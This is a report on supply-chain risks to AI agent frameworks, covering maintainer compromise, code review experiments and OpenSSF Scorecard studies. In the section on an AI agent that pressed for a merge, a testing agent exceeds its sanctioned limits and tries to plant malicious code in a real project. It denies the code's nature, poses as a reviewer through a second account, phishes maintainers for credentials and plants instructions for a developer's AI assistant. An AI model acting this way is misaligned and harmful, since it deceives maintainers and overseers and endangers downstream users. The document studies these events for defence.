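All the libraries in the exposure table have roughly the same reach, so what matters is what developers put in the programs that use them. Likhith lists the credentials usually found alongside Mastra: keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for GitHub and npm. LiteLLM stores its operators' provider keys and can connect to more than 100 providers.

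Okta points out that developers often test agents against real company data and store long-lived tokens in plain settings files. Anyone who copies such a token can use it until someone revokes it. Keeping tokens out of these files may not be enough, because the malware in Microsoft's package also requested new Azure credentials for the machine it was running on.

OpenClaw has a wider reach because it acts on the user's own computer. *ASTELD* reports more than 500,000 copies facing the internet, of which over 30,000 had significant security risks and more than 15,000 had known holes that an attacker could use to run code. These are computers that strangers can attack without a maintainer's help. The total is also a rough minimum for the number of installed copies that a bad release could reach, since copies behind a firewall update too.

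Malicious code can also reach OpenClaw from outside the project. Users install "skills", add-ons that can run alongside local tools and scripts, from a public collection, ClawHub. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* reports that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there. The axios attack in March also reached OpenClaw installations, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), which cites signs of malicious code running on affected machines. Users were exposed because their agent depended on axios, even if they had never heard of it.

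Accidental flaws give attackers another route to the same secrets. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's database of security warnings for terms related to language models. They found 295 warnings from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 packages, 33 of which turned out to be unrelated to language models. Two researchers then independently classified a random sample of 100 warnings about the remaining packages.

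The most common flaws were code injection, in which an outsider gets a program to run their code (24 of the 295 warnings); command injection, a similar flaw (22); and unsafe loading of untrusted data (22). These are familiar flaws, and Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

They also labelled 44% of the sample as supply chain risks, a category from a standard list of risks for language model applications. It covers any danger from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. Because it can apply to an honest mistake in a widely used library, the figure is not the share of packages that attackers hijacked.

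The study is more relevant to long cons than that label suggests, because an insider could disguise a backdoor as a type of flaw that honest developers regularly introduce. Eleven of the warnings involved SQL injection, the type of flaw that led F-Droid's developers to wonder whether their contributor was an attacker. The database records flaws, but not whether anyone introduced them on purpose.

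### What company ownership changes

Companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, LangChain, CrewAI and Mastra run most of the frameworks in the exposure table, which makes these frameworks harder to attack with the method used against xz. The maintainer of xz, Lasse Collin, was a tired volunteer who could decide alone to share control of the project. A company that needs another maintainer can hire one or move an employee from another team, and a persuasive stranger on a mailing list is unlikely to affect that decision.

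A new employee has to pass interviews, sign a contract and be paid. These checks are far from perfect, but a false identity would face more scrutiny than Jia Tan's did. A company can accept code from many outsiders without giving any of them publishing rights. If a maintainer is dishonest, the employer has the authority to remove them, whereas a volunteer project may have nobody with higher permissions than that maintainer.

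Company ownership does much less to prevent account takeover, as the attacks on Mastra, LiteLLM and Cline showed. Companies may make stolen credentials more useful to an attacker by letting one set publish a whole family of packages, as Mastra did. An employee who is bribed, or who joined to do harm, already has the access an outsider would need years to earn. A struggling company can also be sold, along with its packages and accounts, as the Essential Plugin business was.

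A company cannot choose who maintains the outside packages its agent framework needs. CrewAI declares 28 of them. An attacker willing to spend two years gaining a maintainer's trust could bypass the company by offering to help with one of the smaller packages, where there may be only one maintainer, with no one else to consult.

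## Tests of code review against deceptive contributors

A lone maintainer can review outside contributions but has no one to review their own. Larger projects can require a second reviewer for every change, and security experts surveyed by Ladisa and colleagues rated code review above every other safeguard. Those ratings were opinions, and there is less evidence on how often reviewers catch harmful changes from contributors who seem helpful. Several experiments have measured how well developers spot planted flaws, but very few tests have involved a contributor who was actively lying.

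### Planted flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of Java for a program that manages employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told participants that the study was about improving code review and did not mention security. Eighty participants reviewed code vulnerable to SQL injection, the type of flaw that F-Droid's developers caught in 2020. The other 66 reviewed a version that did not check a number the user entered, so the user could gain by entering a negative one.

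On the first reading, 52 of the 80 participants whose code contained the SQL injection found it, but only 14 of the 66 whose code contained the unchecked number did. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 never did, including 45 who had the unchecked number. Both flaws come from trusting outside input, but SQL injection is a textbook example, and many participants recognised the pattern.

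Inattention explains only part of this. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and about half the participants found it. Some who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether reminding reviewers at the start to look for security problems would help. They gave 150 developers a change with two flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive data, and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the 33 who received no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 the second. Two more groups received the same request and a security checklist, which for one group covered only points relevant to the change. Neither did significantly better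 than the group that received only the request.

| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% | 32% |
| Sensitive data in an error message (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 21% | 61% |

The 2021 figures come from the same people looking a second time, while the 2022 figures compare separate groups. Several of the unprompted reviewers in 2022 said they had focused on other things, such as the code's structure. Three said finding this kind of problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would do a security assessment.

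Everyone in both experiments reviewed code with a real flaw, so the results don't show how many false alarms a prompt would cause. Participants also read a short, self-contained change by a stranger. A maintainer knows the project better, which should help, but also knows the contributor. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research linking a contributor's history in a project to how likely reviewers are to accept their changes. Reviewers have good reasons to use that history, but an attacker running a long con spends years building it.

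Studies of real projects suggest that the quality of review matters more than the number of reviewers. *SeRe* (2026), which introduces a collection of security-related reviews, summarises several of them. One found that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open source browser behind Google Chrome, concerned security. Another, by Thompson and Wagner, covered 3,126 open source projects and found that thorough review was strongly linked to fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers had little effect. The paper on the 2021 experiment cites other studies in which extra reviewers did help, and one of Chromium that contradicted them. The links between review and vulnerabilities are correlations, and a well-run project may have fewer vulnerabilities partly because its programmers are careful too.

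### The University of Minnesota study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's reviewers without telling them. Using false names, they sent the kernel's developers a handful of patches, most of them deliberately flawed. In a paper accepted by a leading security conference for 2021, they argued that a malicious contributor could get flaws past the reviewers. They said they had stepped in before any of the flawed patches could be merged.

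The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a committee elected by kernel developers, later examined the episode and concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored every patch that was actually faulty. The researchers and the kernel developers drew opposite lessons from the same handful of emailed patches, which was too small a sample to give a reliable detection rate.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the research group sent more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. Within a week, Wu and Lu had apologised and withdrawn their paper. Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and wasted the time of maintainers, some of them volunteers. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not human-subjects research.

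Kernel developers then had to check whether they could trust the university's earlier contributions. They reviewed 435 again and found that most were correct, but 39 contained mistakes that still needed fixing. No one has shown that those mistakes were deliberate, but they had passed ordinary review, and a reviewer who misses an honest error would probably miss the same error from an attacker.

Repeating the experiment ethically would require warning the reviewers, and the 2022 experiment shows how much a warning can change the result. Some of the best recent evidence therefore comes from incidents that nobody planned as tests of code review.

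### An AI agent that pressed for a merge

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, set off one of these tests in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent practises breaking in and finding protected data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had sent malicious code to a real open source project on GitHub, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

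The institute then reviewed every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), that agent mistakenly concluded that infecting a GitHub project called myNetwork would give it control of a machine in the exercise. The project and its developer had no connection with the test. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent researched the people involved, opened a pull request containing malicious code and spent 34 hours trying to get it merged.

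Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who was not part of the project, read the code and publicly warned the maintainer that it was malicious. The agent denied it, changed the code and kept asking for a merge. It also used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, confirmed that it was malicious and stood by his warning. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

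As well as trying to persuade the maintainer to approve the change, the agent sent the maintainer and another developer deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads, to try to get the credentials it needed to merge the change itself. Human attackers in the earlier cases had mostly used persuasion and account takeover separately.

The discussion had several of the warning signs that Ginn and Arasaratnam listed after xz: an unknown contributor, persistent requests and an endorsement from another unknown account. Despite these signs, and although he had already read the code, Demir began to wonder whether he was wrong. Running the code gave him evidence that did not depend on whom he believed. It is uncertain what would have happened without him. The institute credits the maintainer with catching the code, while both news accounts say Demir's warning came first.

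The institute lists several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models were not running as the public would use them. The agents had been neither told to deceive anyone nor told not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not finish the task without exceeding its limits, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Their written reasoning was inconsistent on whether they were acting in the real world, and the institute was still analysing that reasoning when it published its account in August. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

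The figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, but The Hacker News points out that the institute has not shown it tested them under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

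The maintainer's refusal is therefore one success for human review under favourable conditions. The contributor was new, the code was malicious from the start and a stranger happened to look. The institute concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier as a backup.

### Fedora's installer

Two months earlier, reviewers at Fedora, a Linux distribution, had been less successful against an agent that may have meant no harm. On 27 May 2026, a member of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to other developers about an account that seemed to be using an AI system to resolve bugs. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports about packages it did not maintain, closed others with confident but sometimes wrong explanations, and sent changes to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora.

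One of the account's changes to Anaconda was incorrect, and people said so at the time. The account replied with more machine-written explanations until the maintainer gave in and merged the change. Another developer later could not work out the source of the claim that the change prevented a crash, since the setting it chose was already the default. The installer team removed the account's changes the next day, but two had already gone into a version of Anaconda built two days earlier.

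The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had since recovered them. The quality assurance developer doubted this because the new messages did not read like the owner's earlier ones. He could not tell whether the owner's story was true, the owner had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled the account and was writing the replies. The developer found nothing outright malicious in the changes he checked. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the account lost its group privileges in Fedora and that several other projects had accepted some of the agent's changes.

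The earliest suspicious activity dated from 7 April, so the agent had been active for about seven weeks. Reviewers looking at one pull request at a time saw an eager newcomer who answered every question. The problem became clear when one person read the account's whole history across many packages. A developer on the installer team wrote that the team had spent a lot of time reviewing these changes and that the replies had been a bit odd but always plausible. He added that preparation for an attack like the one on xz might look very similar.

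### The cost of patience and the cost of review

The attack on xz took a skilled person, or perhaps several, about two and a half years. Few criminals would spend that long on one package. An AI agent can fix small bugs and answer questions politely in many projects at once, for as long as someone pays for the computing. Attackers could then target minor packages with a single maintainer, including those that agent frameworks depend on, and the operation could still be worth the money if most attempts failed.

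Long-term infiltration by an agent is still a projection, as there is no published case of an agent that earned commit rights through months of useful work and then abused them. The institute's agent submitted malicious code from a new account straight away. The Fedora agent made plausible contributions for weeks, but nobody has shown that it was preparing an attack. Both incidents show that current agents can answer objections well enough to make a correct reviewer hesitate or give way.

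Reviewing code has not become easier at the same rate as writing it. Studies summarised by Rahman and colleagues found that many pull requests written by agents receive no human review, and that reviewers go through more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Practitioners also complain that contributions now take much less effort to produce than to check. The extra volume helps attackers even if they submit none of it, because tired reviewers have less time for each change.

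Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they judge changes written by people and by AI. About 65% started with less trust in AI-written changes, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving one. If they still had doubts after review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. They also gave less weight to the author's track record. If reviewers behave this way in practice, it would be harder for an attacker to exploit trust built up over time.

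There are two reasons to doubt that they do. First, the survey records what people say about their own habits, but an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, tested 385 developers and found no clear effect from labelling a change as human-written or AI-written. Developers were more likely to accept an incorrect change when the code was more complex. Second, reviewers have to know whether a contributor is a person or an agent. Demir thought he was arguing with people, and Fedora's installer team initially took the agent for an enthusiastic volunteer.

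### Requiring a second approver

A rule that two people must approve every change is most effective at stopping a single person, or a single stolen account, from merging code alone. xz had no such rule, so Jia Tan could merge code without anyone's agreement. At myNetwork, the agent was trying to steal credentials to merge its own pull request. Requiring someone else's approval would have blocked the merge even if the theft had worked, provided the rule also applied to administrators.

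The rule also counts only approvals from accounts with write access, so false supporters such as the agent's second account can argue for a change but not approve it. Projects should also cancel approvals whenever the code changes. The agent replaced its code more than once during the discussion, so an approval of one version could have carried over to a later one.

The second benefit, a better chance of noticing harmful code, is smaller than it sounds. For the flaw that 3% of unprompted reviewers found in 2022, the chance that at least one of two such reviewers would notice it is about 6% if they work independently. One reviewer asked to look for security problems had a 46% chance, and two would have about 71%. Real reviewers often miss the same problems, so the gain from a second one is probably lower than these estimates.

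Asking reviewers for a separate security reading is therefore an easy improvement, at least for changes to sensitive parts of a project such as login code and build scripts. It is less clear how long the effect would last, because participants in the experiment received the request only once, and a reviewer who sees the same reminder on every pull request may stop noticing it. Scorecard, the automated rating tool, can check whether a project reviews its changes, but not how carefully reviewers read them.

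Two-person approval rules also fail when one attacker controls both accounts. In October, LiteLLM's attacker started a malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. A social engineer could gain the same control more slowly by getting two false identities promoted. Projects with only one maintainer cannot adopt such a rule.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can provide a second review in a project with only one maintainer, and it doesn't get tired. In recent tests, AI reviewers found many flaws that human reviewers had missed, though how many depends heavily on the model and the task.

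Sashiko, a Linux Foundation project, uses AI to review every change proposed on the Linux kernel's main mailing list. Its developers tested it on past bugs, using the last 1,000 kernel changes marked as fixing an earlier mistake. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, it identified 53.6% of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the sample, so adding Sashiko to their reviews would have caught about half of these bugs. The test does not show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, because the sample left out the bugs they had caught.

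*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine major systems, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The weakest model caught 32.5% and the strongest 78.1%. Among the security tools built around the models, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it returned no finding, while Anthropic's Defending Code raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

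Results are poorer for general code review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review agents on a range of real defects, and even the strongest found only about a third of them. It also reports engineers' complaints that useless comments from these agents slow them down. In a small project, the tired maintainer who would otherwise have reviewed the code has to read the AI's comments, and a 78% detection rate is much less useful if that maintainer has learned to skip the warnings.

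None of these three tests measured deliberate deception, since the flaws were mostly ordinary mistakes and nobody was there to explain them away. The testing tool Lily is more relevant because Kokkonis and colleagues tested it on backdoors, and because it monitors what a program does, whatever the contributor writes about it. Its alarms usually point the maintainer to fewer than a dozen lines of code, even in a release that changes millions. But it cannot find a backdoor that was there before the project started using it.

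An AI reviewer also has to read text written by strangers, who may try to manipulate it. In the July incident, the agent left instructions for the myNetwork developer's AI coding assistant in a bug report on another of his projects. A similar weakness in Cline's bug-sorting agent had exposed Cline's publishing credentials. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to comment on and block changes but not merge them, and it should run without access to publishing tokens. An attacker who fooled it would still have to get past a person.

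### Releases that no reviewer sees

All of these safeguards apply to proposed changes in a repository. Kokkonis and colleagues describe three ways of inserting a backdoor: malicious commits, tampering with a release file, and compromising a package that the project depends on. Only malicious commits have to pass through the project's own code review.

The attacks on axios, Mastra and Microsoft's agent-framework all took those other routes, so even perfect review of every commit would not have stopped them. A project that requires two approvals for a one-line fix may still let one person, or an attacker with one stolen token, upload a release, unless it also controls who can publish and lets users check that each release matches the source.

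## Statistical studies: what security scorecards predict

Someone choosing an agent framework has only public evidence of how its maintainers review code and protect their publishing tokens, such as whether a second person approved recent changes. OpenSSF Scorecard collects this evidence automatically and rates each project from 0 to 10. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched it in November 2020 to reduce the work of judging packages by hand, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022). OpenSSF now scans a million widely used projects every week and publishes the results.

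Studies conflict on whether projects with higher security scores have fewer known vulnerabilities. None of the three main studies tested whether scores predict hijacked accounts or malicious releases.

### The checks and the total

Scorecard runs 18 checks by default and scores each from 0 to 10. Each check also has a weight, from 2.5 for low-risk practices to 10 for critical ones. The table sorts the checks by how closely they relate to maintainer compromise. This sorting is a judgement and is not part of OpenSSF's scheme.

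| Check | Weight | What Scorecard looks for | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | No automated jobs that expose the project to strangers' code or text | Direct |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | A second person approved or merged recent changes | Direct |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | Settings that block unapproved changes | Direct |
| Token-Permissions | 7.5 | Automated jobs with read-only access by default | Direct |
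| Contributors | 2.5 | Recent contributors from several organisations | Direct |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | Signature files next to releases on GitHub | Partial |
| Binary-Artifacts | 7.5 | No executable files that reviewers cannot read | Partial |
| Maintained | 7.5 | Regular activity in the last 90 days | Partial |
| Packaging | 5 | An automated job that publishes the package | Partial |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 5 | Exact versions of the tools used in the build | Partial |
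| Vulnerabilities | 7.5 | No known flaws left unfixed | Ordinary bugs |
| Dependency-Update-Tool | 7.5 | A tool that proposes updates to dependencies | Ordinary bugs |
| Fuzzing | 5 | Tests that feed in random data | Ordinary bugs |
| SAST | 5 | Tools that scan source code for mistakes | Ordinary bugs |
| Security-Policy | 5 | Instructions for reporting a flaw | Ordinary bugs |
| CI-Tests | 2.5 | Automated tests before a merge | Ordinary bugs |
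| CII-Best-Practices | 2.5 | A badge from a separate OpenSSF programme | Little |
| License | 2.5 | A published licence | Little |

Scorecard's total is a weighted average of its check scores. If it cannot find enough evidence for a check, it records −1 and leaves that check out of the average.

LangChain's result from 4 August 2025, which ecosyste.ms stores, shows how this works. Here are four of its checks.

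| Check | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Code-Review | 6 | 7.5 | 45 |
| Branch-Protection | 3 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Token-Permissions | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Sum | | 32.5 | 167.5 |

LangChain's combined score for these four checks is 5.2 (167.5 divided by 32.5). It scored 6 on Code-Review because 19 of its last 30 changes had an approval. It scored 3 on Branch-Protection because it prevented anyone from deleting the main branch or rewriting its history but did not require an approver. It scored 0 on Token-Permissions because some automated jobs, including the one that makes releases, had permission to change the repository.

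LangChain's total on the OpenSSF Scorecard was 5.5, based on the 14 checks that produced a score. If the project had stopped reviewing code altogether, its total would have fallen only to 5.0. If it had also started fuzzing, its total would have been 5.6.

### What the checks can and cannot see

OpenSSF's Code-Review check treats a change as reviewed if someone approved it on GitHub, or if one person wrote it and another merged it. According to OpenSSF's documentation, the second person might miss malicious code, work with the attacker or be a sockpuppet. Reviews by bots, including AI reviewers, do not count because they do not guarantee that a second person understands the change, so a lone maintainer gets no credit for adding an AI reviewer.

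The other relevant checks have gaps too. The Contributors check relies on the employer people list in their own GitHub profiles, and the weekly scan skips it to save computing costs. Some branch protection settings are visible only to a project's administrators, so an outsider's scan may be incomplete. The May 2024 documentation lists two dangerous patterns for automated jobs: running a stranger's code with the project's privileges, and putting a stranger's text into a script. Cline's weakness in 2026 was a third kind, in which an AI agent read a stranger's text and could reach publishing credentials.

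Scorecard does not check who can publish a package on PyPI or npm, so it would not have detected the new account that appeared among the publishers of Microsoft's agent-framework on the day of the attack. It also cannot check whether maintainers use two-factor login, because GitHub keeps that private. No check can assess a contributor's honesty or motives. Signed-Releases only looks for signatures, and Jia Tan signed the malicious xz releases.

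*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) is more favourable to Scorecard. It matches each Scorecard check to a threat in SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, and concludes that Scorecard is adequate for assessing supply chain security. This shows that the practices address recognised threats, but a project can follow a practice and still suffer the attack it is meant to prevent.

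### Scores for xz and for agent frameworks

On the evening Freund disclosed the xz backdoor, a developer ran Scorecard on the repository. According to jvt.me's *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz/liblzma* (2024), xz scored 0 on Branch-Protection, and 0 on Code-Review because 29 of its last 30 changes had no review. The post doesn't give an overall score. The weakness was real, since Jia Tan could merge code alone.

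Low scores on some Scorecard checks are common. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) collected Scorecard results for 146,951 npm packages, of which 74.6% scored 0 on Code-Review and 85.9% on Branch-Protection. Even if every project compromised through long-term social engineering had scored 0 on Code-Review, a 0 would mean a risk only about a third higher than the average package's. The check may be more informative for popular packages, where review is probably more common.

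*Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites a finding that 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 on the Maintained check. OpenSSF warns that some small, finished packages need no maintenance, so a 0 may be harmless. A project gets the top score with one commit a week for 90 days, and an attacker's commits count as much as anyone else's, so Jia Tan's steady work on xz would have helped its score.

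Few agent projects have an easily available, dated scorecard result. The table includes LangChain, its unofficial Go version (from DepScope's *github.com/tmc/langchaingo*), and Bifrost, a gateway similar to LiteLLM (from ecosyste.ms). For comparison, it also includes setec, a very new repository in OpenSSF's (2026) results.

| Project | Total | Date | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 5.5 | 4 August 2025 | 19 of 30 recent changes approved |
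| LangChain for Go | 4.7 | 2026 | One active maintainer in three months |
| Bifrost | 6.6 | 1 April 2026 | Branch-Protection not scored because of an internal error |
| setec | 5.4 | 20 April 2026 | None of 27 changes approved |

These are high scores by open source standards. About 90% of the npm packages in Zahan and Williams' sample scored 3.6 or less, and the median for the Apache Software Foundation's repositories was 3.9, according to *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026). But setec, which was less than 90 days old and had no approved changes, scored almost the same as LangChain, one of the most widely used agent frameworks. And Bifrost's 6.6 leaves out one of the checks that matter most for maintainer compromise.

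Published accounts of the 2026 hijackings do not give the projects' Scorecard totals from before the attacks. OpenSSF's dataset stores results by date, so a researcher could look for them. Other ratings can mislead even after an attack. DepScope's page for LiteLLM carried a warning not to install it because of malicious code, beside a health score of 75 out of 100 with full marks for security.

### Do higher scores mean fewer vulnerabilities?

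In the first large test, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) matched Scorecard results to two vulnerability databases for 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. Each additional point on the total score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected fewer. The relationship was weak, and the total score explained only 4% of the variation between packages. Models that used the individual checks explained at most 12%.

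The most likely explanation is popularity. The packages averaged 72 million downloads in a year and 427 direct dependents. Popular packages tend to have better security practices, and they also attract more people looking for flaws. Zahan and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not have the data to separate the two effects. Every package in their sample also had at least one reported vulnerability, so they could not test whether a high score makes a package more likely to have none.

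In the same year, the security company Sonatype trained models on Scorecard results from 12,786 Java projects to identify those with known vulnerabilities. According to Zahan and colleagues, the checks most useful to the models were Code-Review, Binary-Artifacts, Pinned-Dependencies and Branch-Protection. This ranking does not show whether a higher score on each check meant fewer vulnerabilities or more.

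Zahan and Williams designed their 2025 study to fix the problems of the first one. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, included those in a project's dependencies, and adjusted for downloads, contributors, age, size and number of dependencies. They also paired projects above the median score with similar projects below it. This time, higher total scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and faster routine updates.

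The two methods gave opposite results for security fixes. In the regression, higher scores were associated with slightly faster updates of vulnerable dependencies, while in the paired comparison, higher-scoring projects took about 75 days longer. Higher scores went with better results in large, new projects with many contributors and worse results in small, old ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may be a burden for small teams.

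The main result calls for caution because the study's Scorecard totals may already reflect vulnerabilities. Scorecard's total normally includes the Vulnerabilities check, whose score drops as the number of open vulnerabilities rises, and Zahan and Williams describe their total as an average of all 18 checks. If that check was in the total, part of the link between totals and vulnerabilities comes from how the total is calculated. For LangChain, going from 0 to 10 on that check would raise the total by about 0.9 points, which is a lot in a sample where most totals are under 4.

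The size of the effect is also uncertain, more so than its direction. Zahan and Williams interpret their coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per extra point. But their model uses the logarithm of the count, so the coefficient would normally mean a drop of about 75% per point.

The individual checks gave mixed results. Projects that scored better on Code-Review had more open vulnerabilities, even after matching. Zahan and Williams think review may bring more flaws to light, which would be a sign of health. That is plausible, but then a high count could mean either poor code or careful reviewers, which makes it hard to use as a measure of success. They also have only one snapshot of each project, so they cannot tell whether the security practices or the vulnerability counts came first. A project with a wealthy sponsor may have both better habits and fewer flaws because it can afford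 more staff.

These studies do not measure the risk of maintainer compromise. Known vulnerabilities are usually honest mistakes. The 2026 hijackings whose cause is known began with deception or stolen credentials, and fixing dependencies quickly would not have prevented them.

A direct test would compare the Scorecard results of hijacked packages from before the attack with those of similar packages that nobody hijacked. Counts of malicious packages would not be enough, because many are new packages with no earlier project to score. The comparison would also need to match packages closely on popularity. Attackers prefer popular packages, which tend to score higher, so a study that failed to do this could wrongly conclude that good security practices attract hijackers. Popularity probably distorted the 2022 result in a similar way.

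### What the scores are for

OpenSSF does not present the total as a certificate of trust. It says that Scorecard's checks produce false positives and false negatives, that the total does not show which practices a project follows, and that the tool is not meant to be a definitive report or a requirement for every project. On this view, the studies test something OpenSSF never promised. Scorecard is meant to show maintainers what to improve, and most low scores come with instructions for fixing them.

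This is a good argument for using the tool as a checklist. LangChain's maintainers could raise their Branch-Protection score by requiring an approval for every change, which would also stop an attacker with one stolen account from merging code. They can see that this is worth doing without a study of 100,000 packages.

The defence is weaker for users. OpenSSF also says it created Scorecard to help users "judge whether their dependencies are safe", and a single score out of 10 makes it easy to use the tool that way. Since version 5, users can instead check for specific behaviours, such as whether a project's owners have archived it, which is a better way to use the tool for maintainer compromise. A user might ignore the total and ask why one person can merge code alone in a framework that handles their cloud credentials. It is more practical to ask this of a few critical packages, because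 rejecting every dependency that scores 0 on Code-Review would exclude about three-quarters of the npm packages in the 2025 sample.

### Badges and baselines

Maintainers earn the OpenSSF Best Practices Badge, at passing, silver or gold level, by filling in a questionnaire about their own project. The questionnaire covers practices that an automated scan cannot see, and maintainers can explain their answers, but a dishonest maintainer could give false ones. Gold requires more than one developer. Badge pages, such as the one for OpenSSF's *shim-audit-verify*, carry a notice that no set of practices can guarantee software without defects. Scorecard's badge check gives 10 points for gold and 5 for passing, but it has the lowest weight, so gold adds only about a quarter of a point to the total when all 18 checks have a score.

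OpenSSF's newer Open Source Project Security Baseline lists requirements at three levels. Each requirement is pass or fail and the results are not averaged, so fuzzing cannot make up for missing review. Level 2 requires projects to list the people who have access to sensitive resources. Level 3 requires approval from someone other than the author before a merge, and a policy of reviewing collaborators before giving them more permissions. OpenSSF began enforcing additional criteria on 1 June 2026.

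The Baseline's requirements address maintainer compromise more directly than anything in Scorecard. Under them, event-stream's author would have had to consider who right9ctrl was before handing over publishing rights. But the Baseline still relies on projects' own reports, and a review of Jia Tan in 2022 would have found a helpful contributor with a good record.

### Counting the people a project depends on

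A project's "bus factor" is the number of people it could lose before its work stopped. A rough estimate is the smallest number of people who together wrote half of the commits. The ecosyste.ms score for how widely commits are spread gives an approximate answer.

LangChain scored 0.894, so its most active contributor wrote about 11% of the commits, and at least five people together would account for half. LiteLLM had 375 contributors in October 2025 but scored only 0.441, according to ecosyste.ms' *github.com/berriai/litellm*. One person had written about 56% of its commits, so its bus factor was one. CrewAI also has a bus factor of one, as does LangChain for Go, where one author did 58% of the work.

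A low bus factor is a reasonable warning sign of long-term social engineering, because tired maintainers working alone are the most likely to accept a stranger's help, as happened with xz and event-stream. A low bus factor predicts account takeover poorly, since neither attack on LiteLLM depended on who wrote the code.

These measures also improve whenever a second person starts sharing the work, whoever that person is. As Jia Tan took over more of Collin's duties, xz would have looked less dependent on one maintainer.

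## Operating records: login, publishing and delay controls

Scorecard examines a project's repository, so it doesn't cover how maintainers log in to PyPI or npm or upload releases there. The registries set those rules and have tightened them repeatedly since mid-2025, mainly to prevent account takeover.

| Control | What it checks | Attack it addresses | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | A second proof of identity as well as a password | Stolen password | Malware on the maintainer's computer; tokens that skip the check |
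| Limits on publishing tokens | The token's age and powers | Old or leaked token | A token used soon after its theft |
| Trusted publishing | Whether the upload comes from an approved build system | Stolen publishing token | Someone who can start or alter the build |
| Provenance attestation | Which source code and build system produced the file | Upload from outside the project's build system | Malicious code that goes through the build |
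| Reproducible build | Whether the file matches the public source code | Altered release file | Malicious code in the source |
| Cooldown | How long the release has been public | Malicious release that someone finds quickly | One that nobody notices during the delay |

Two-factor login, token limits and trusted publishing do little against someone who has earned or bought the publishing rights, as Jia Tan and the buyer of Essential Plugin did.

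### Two-factor login

With two-factor login, a stolen password is not enough, because the registry also asks for a second proof of identity, often a six-digit code from a phone app. Attackers can get around this with a fake login page that passes the victim's code to the real site before it expires. Attackers did this to PyPI maintainers in July 2025. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, the attack failed against login methods that work only on the registry's real address, such as hardware security keys.

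PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of its active users had set up a second factor that resists phishing. It also introduced an email check for people who log in with one-time codes.

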